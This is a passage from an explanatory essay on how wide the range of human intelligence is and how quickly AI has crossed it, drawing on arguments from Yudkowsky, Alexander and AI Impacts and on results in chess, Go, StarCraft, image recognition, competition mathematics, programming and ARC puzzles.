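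Grace considers, but leaves open, whether an AI that worked more like a brain would cross the range faster. She estimates very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300 rating points. She assumes a correlation of one-third between brain size and intelligence, and counts a doubling as about seven standard deviations of brain size. At that rate, seven doublings would cover the range from beginner to champion. The correlations of 0.19 to 0.24 found in larger studies would reduce her estimate to about 170 to 220 points, still several times the figure for chess programs. But both estimates extend a weak trend among people to brains far larger than anyone has, and the same trend gives absurd results for elephants.

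### Harmful mutations

In his Slate Star Codex essay "Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse," Scott Alexander tried to reconcile Yudkowsky's argument with the evidence that human intelligence spans a wide range. He took his first explanation, harmful mutations, from AI Impacts. Every child is born with some new mutations, and natural selection gradually removes the harmful ones. The number of harmful mutations people carry settles where these two processes balance.

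An invented example shows how harmful mutations could produce a wide range of ability. Suppose each child gets two new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation reduces the number of children a person raises by 2 per cent. Selection removes about 2 per cent of the mutations each generation, so the average settles at 100 per person, where the two lost balance the two gained. By chance, some people will carry about 70 and others about 130. If each mutation also lowers mental ability by 1 per cent, people with 70 will be about 1.8 times as able as people with 130. If each lowers it by 2 per cent, the ratio is 3.4. Most of Wechsler's ratios fall below about 3, so modest assumptions can give a spread of the right size.

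None of these numbers depends on how hard it would be to design a better brain. AI Impacts therefore argues that we should expect people to vary considerably in intelligence whether it is easy or hard to improve, so the variation is weak evidence either way. Grace allows that the human range would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain.

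Alexander usually likes explanations based on mutations, but he thinks this one is inadequate because it can explain why Einstein differed from an average person, but not why that difference should be large compared with the difference between an average person and a mouse. This objection is right, but it doesn't weaken Grace's argument that the human range is weak evidence about engineering effort.

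*Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) raises another difficulty. Faults that affected the whole brain, such as poor insulation of nerve fibres, should make a person worse at nearly everything, but some people are brilliant in many fields and bad at mathematics. Barnett's version of the explanation accounts for this better. He imagines a hundred identical machines, each with a different broken part. Some stop working, some slow down or sometimes fail, and some work as before because the part didn't matter. Mutations that damage particular parts could produce uneven talents, while those that damage shared parts could produce the general factor.

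### Minds not built for the task

Alexander's second explanation is that human brains evolved for tasks such as moving through trees, and have to play chess in a roundabout way. He compares this to a girl whose parents locked her expensive computer so it runs only the building game *Minecraft*. If she builds a calculator out of the game's blocks, the calculator will do only a few operations a second, however fast the computer is. People may similarly differ in how much of their brain's power they can apply to chess. The worst players would then be close to the lowest possible level, even though their brains are very powerful.

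If this is right, people should differ much less on tasks for which the brain did evolve. Alexander tested this with driving, which depends on recognising objects and coordinating movements. When he wrote in 2017, self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers, which suggested that people's abilities vary widely even at driving. The slow progress he noticed was real, but Waymo's driverless taxis have since improved, and the company reports fewer injuries per mile than for human drivers in the same cities.

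Driving isn't a very clean test, however, because people need training and differ in how cautious they are. Recognising objects in photographs is closer to what evolution prepared people for, and AI took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. This explanation therefore has some support, but we can't use it to estimate how wide the range is on tasks such as scientific research, which no brain evolved to do.

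### Uneven abilities

A machine may also seem to stay within the human range for years because it is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Alexander's example is a self-driving car that reacts instantly and never gets lost, but copes badly with ice or animals. Suppose a job needs five skills, and AI takes two years to cross the human range on each. If it starts on a new skill every five years, it will take 22 years to get from the worst human level on the first skill to the best human level on the last, so the job will appear to have a wide human range even though each skill has a narrow one.

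Alexander accepts that this happens but finds it surprising that the average of such extremes falls within the human range so often. One of his readers offered a good answer, which is that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance. A computer would easily win at compiling spreadsheets and, in 2017, would easily have lost at political charm, so nobody organises matches in either. The tasks on which AI stayed at human level for decades are also the ones that made interesting contests during that time.

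### Humans far beyond other animals

In his last explanation, Alexander proposes that Hofstadter was right. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The idiot is still well ahead of the chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies within the human range. A project that reached chimpanzee level in five years and kept gaining four points a year would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's level and spend 37 of them between the idiot and Einstein.

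Alexander finds this hard to believe but sees nothing to rule it out. He compares people with blue whales, two subspecies of which differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. This is true in tonnes, but as a ratio the difference between the whales is trivial compared with that between the bacterium and the elephant. Switching from differences to ratios has a smaller effect on his invented scores, with the range from idiot to Einstein taking up 79 per cent of the distance from mouse to Einstein in points and 46 per cent in doublings. Brain measurements can also be compared either way, so they can't confirm his scale.

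Even if the range of intelligence is wide, AI might cross it very quickly. Alexander points out that if evolution raised human intelligence so far above the chimpanzee's in a short time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen.

### Learning ability and competence

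Barnett thinks both sides confuse what people can do with how well they can learn. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen has played for hours a day since he was five and Barnett has hardly played at all, so Carlsen's huge advantage comes mostly from practice. Barnett expects people with the same background and motivation to learn new tasks at broadly similar rates, and the studies of students' learning rates weakly support this.

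For AI, this distinction separates the time researchers take to develop a program from the time the program takes to learn. Chess programs took decades to progress from beginner to champion. But in 2017 AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind, started with random moves and could beat one of the strongest chess programs after about four hours of training. A single learning program can cross the human range in hours, even if researchers need half a century to invent it. It may also learn less efficiently than people. Barnett notes that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier program for the board game Go, needed a hundred million games to reach the level of the champion Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000.

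### Raw ability or accumulated culture

Yudkowsky assumes in his scale that the gap between a chimpanzee and a person is large. Unlike chimpanzees, people build rockets, but to do so they need knowledge that other people worked out over centuries. People 12,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do but no writing or algebra. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861, in a region where Aboriginal people had long lived. They ate a local plant without knowing how to prepare it safely.

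Such cases show how little an intelligent person can do without the right culture. But culture alone doesn't explain the gap between species. In the 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months. She outperformed him on some tasks but never learned to speak. The ability to absorb culture is therefore part of what separates the species. Herrmann's tests also suggest this, since toddlers beat chimpanzees on social tasks but not on physical ones.

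If a modest improvement in learning from others let knowledge build up over generations, a small gap in individual ability between humans and chimpanzees could have produced a much larger gap in performance. The distance from idiot to Einstein would then no longer look tiny compared with the distance from chimpanzee to idiot. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so humans could pull ahead suddenly once that ability began to matter. AI developers try to make every system useful, so he expects fewer sudden jumps in AI. Language models also learn from human writing from the start, so they don't have to accumulate that culture themselves.

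### How long AI took in games and image recognition

We can avoid some of these arguments by looking at how long AI took to cross the human range on particular tasks. The table gives AI Impacts' estimates.

| Task | From first attempt to beginner | From beginner to top human level | Dates of the second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | 49 years | 1957–2006 |
| Checkers | about 4 years | 38 years | 1956–1994 |
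| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years | before 1987–2017 |
| *StarCraft* | about 0 years | 21 years | 1998–2018 |
| Naming objects in photos | over 14 years | 3 years | 2012–2015 |

Evidence from the four games suggests that the range of human ability is wide. Machine victory in chess is usually dated to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 2006, when the best program's rating exceeded the highest any human had achieved, but warns that the sources for early ratings are poor. By its figures, programs gained about 43 rating points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. Progress therefore did not noticeably change speed at the top human level, although ratings from computer tournaments may not be quite comparable with human ones.

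AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* counts the checkers program Chinook as reaching the top of the human range in 1994. Chinook had drawn six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of cancer. In 2007, researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. No player can therefore do better than draw against a perfect opponent, and humans had already come close to that limit. Chess and Go programs had more room to improve beyond the best humans.

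How long programs took to cross the human range in Go depends on where the range begins. Alexander once cited Go as evidence for Yudkowsky, because programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating Lee Sedol within about six months. But Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. Both accounts are correct, and the six months cover only the range from professional to champion.

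*StarCraft* is a war game in which players command armies in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dates AI's arrival at a high professional level to 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a player ranked about 13th in that year's championship circuit. According to Scientific American, critics thought the matches were unfair. A program that gives commands faster than a human can may win without planning better, so the date depends on the speed limit organisers set.

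AI's progress at naming objects in photographs suggests that the range of human ability is narrow, but the human baselines are weak. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its beginner level on five of the organisation's staff and their friends, who got between 74 and 89 per cent right. The top level, 94.9 per cent, came from the better of two researchers who had practised. Nobody makes a career of this task, so a person who trained as hard as a chess champion might do better, in which case AI would have needed more than three years to cross the human range.

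The medical case is also hard to interpret. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* looks at programs that detect eye damage caused by diabetes. She puts the advance from just below expert level to slightly above it at about ten years, but the programs she cites date from 1996 and 2016, twenty years apart. The advance was slow even though it covered only the top of the human range. The 1996 program correctly identified 88 per cent of diseased eyes and 84 per cent of healthy ones, while eye doctors averaged 82 and 95 per cent.

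Board games are overrepresented in this evidence because they have ratings and long records. Their ratings also start at the level of human beginners, who know little beyond the rules. A program that plays chess at all is already near that level, so the games can't show how long AI would take to get from a mouse's abilities to a dull person's. For many other tasks, the data don't exist. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes an attempt to time the advance from the worst human performance to the average and then beyond the best. The attempt changed direction partly because researchers had compared some programs only with experts.

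### Mathematics, programming and puzzles since 2021

Language models have crossed parts of the human range much faster. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40 per cent right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 per cent. The best model they tested got about 7 per cent. Google's Minerva reached 50 per cent in June 2022, and in September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model got about 95 per cent on a sample of the problems. AI therefore went from outscoring the student to outscoring the medallist in little more than two years. However, the problems were public throughout, so later models may have seen some of them in training.

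The Olympiad sets new problems every year. In 2024, DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, but took up to three days on some problems. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold, within the contestants' time limit. About a tenth of the contestants also won gold, and a few got full marks.

Christiano had given an 8 per cent chance that AI would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent. Yudkowsky was closer, but both had thought it unlikely. By Bayes' rule, the result should roughly double the odds of his view relative to Christiano's, which is a modest change for such a striking event.

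Competitive programming can be compared directly with chess because the contest site Codeforces uses ratings based on the Elo formula. OpenAI rated GPT-4 at 392 in March 2023, in the bottom 5 per cent of competitors, and its o3 model at about 2,700 in December 2024, in the top 0.2 per cent. The rating rose by about 1,300 points a year, thirty times the pace of chess programs. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. Short contest problems suit AI better than most programming does, but METR's time horizon, which covers longer software tasks, also rose from minutes to hours between 2023 and 2026.

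ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. At least two people had solved each puzzle, and the average test-taker got about 60 per cent. Leading models scored below 5 per cent at first, then passed 50 per cent in December 2025 and 80 per cent in February 2026, so AI overtook the average test-taker within a year. But the designers had chosen puzzles that people could solve and the models of the time couldn't, and developers then worked to close that gap. Fast progress on such a test doesn't show that AI would cross the human range equally fast on an ordinary job.

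These results are better evidence for a narrow range than anything available when AI Impacts made its case, but they don't fit Yudkowsky's drawing neatly. If abilities lay along one line, a system that could win an Olympiad medal would already have passed the village idiot at everything. But AI systems' abilities are uneven, as GPT-5's scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale showed, and robots still struggle with household jobs that most people find easy. We can therefore date when AI passed a given person on a given task, but not when it reached the village idiot's level overall.

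Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein. He suggests that AI may have reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, and estimates that getting from there to Einstein's level takes less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. Someone who thinks GPT-4 had already reached the village idiot's level in 2023 would date the start of that period a year earlier. The end is harder to date, because Einstein is famous for discoveries rather than test scores, and a system can be better than him at solving the problems it is given without being able to choose a problem as important as relativity.
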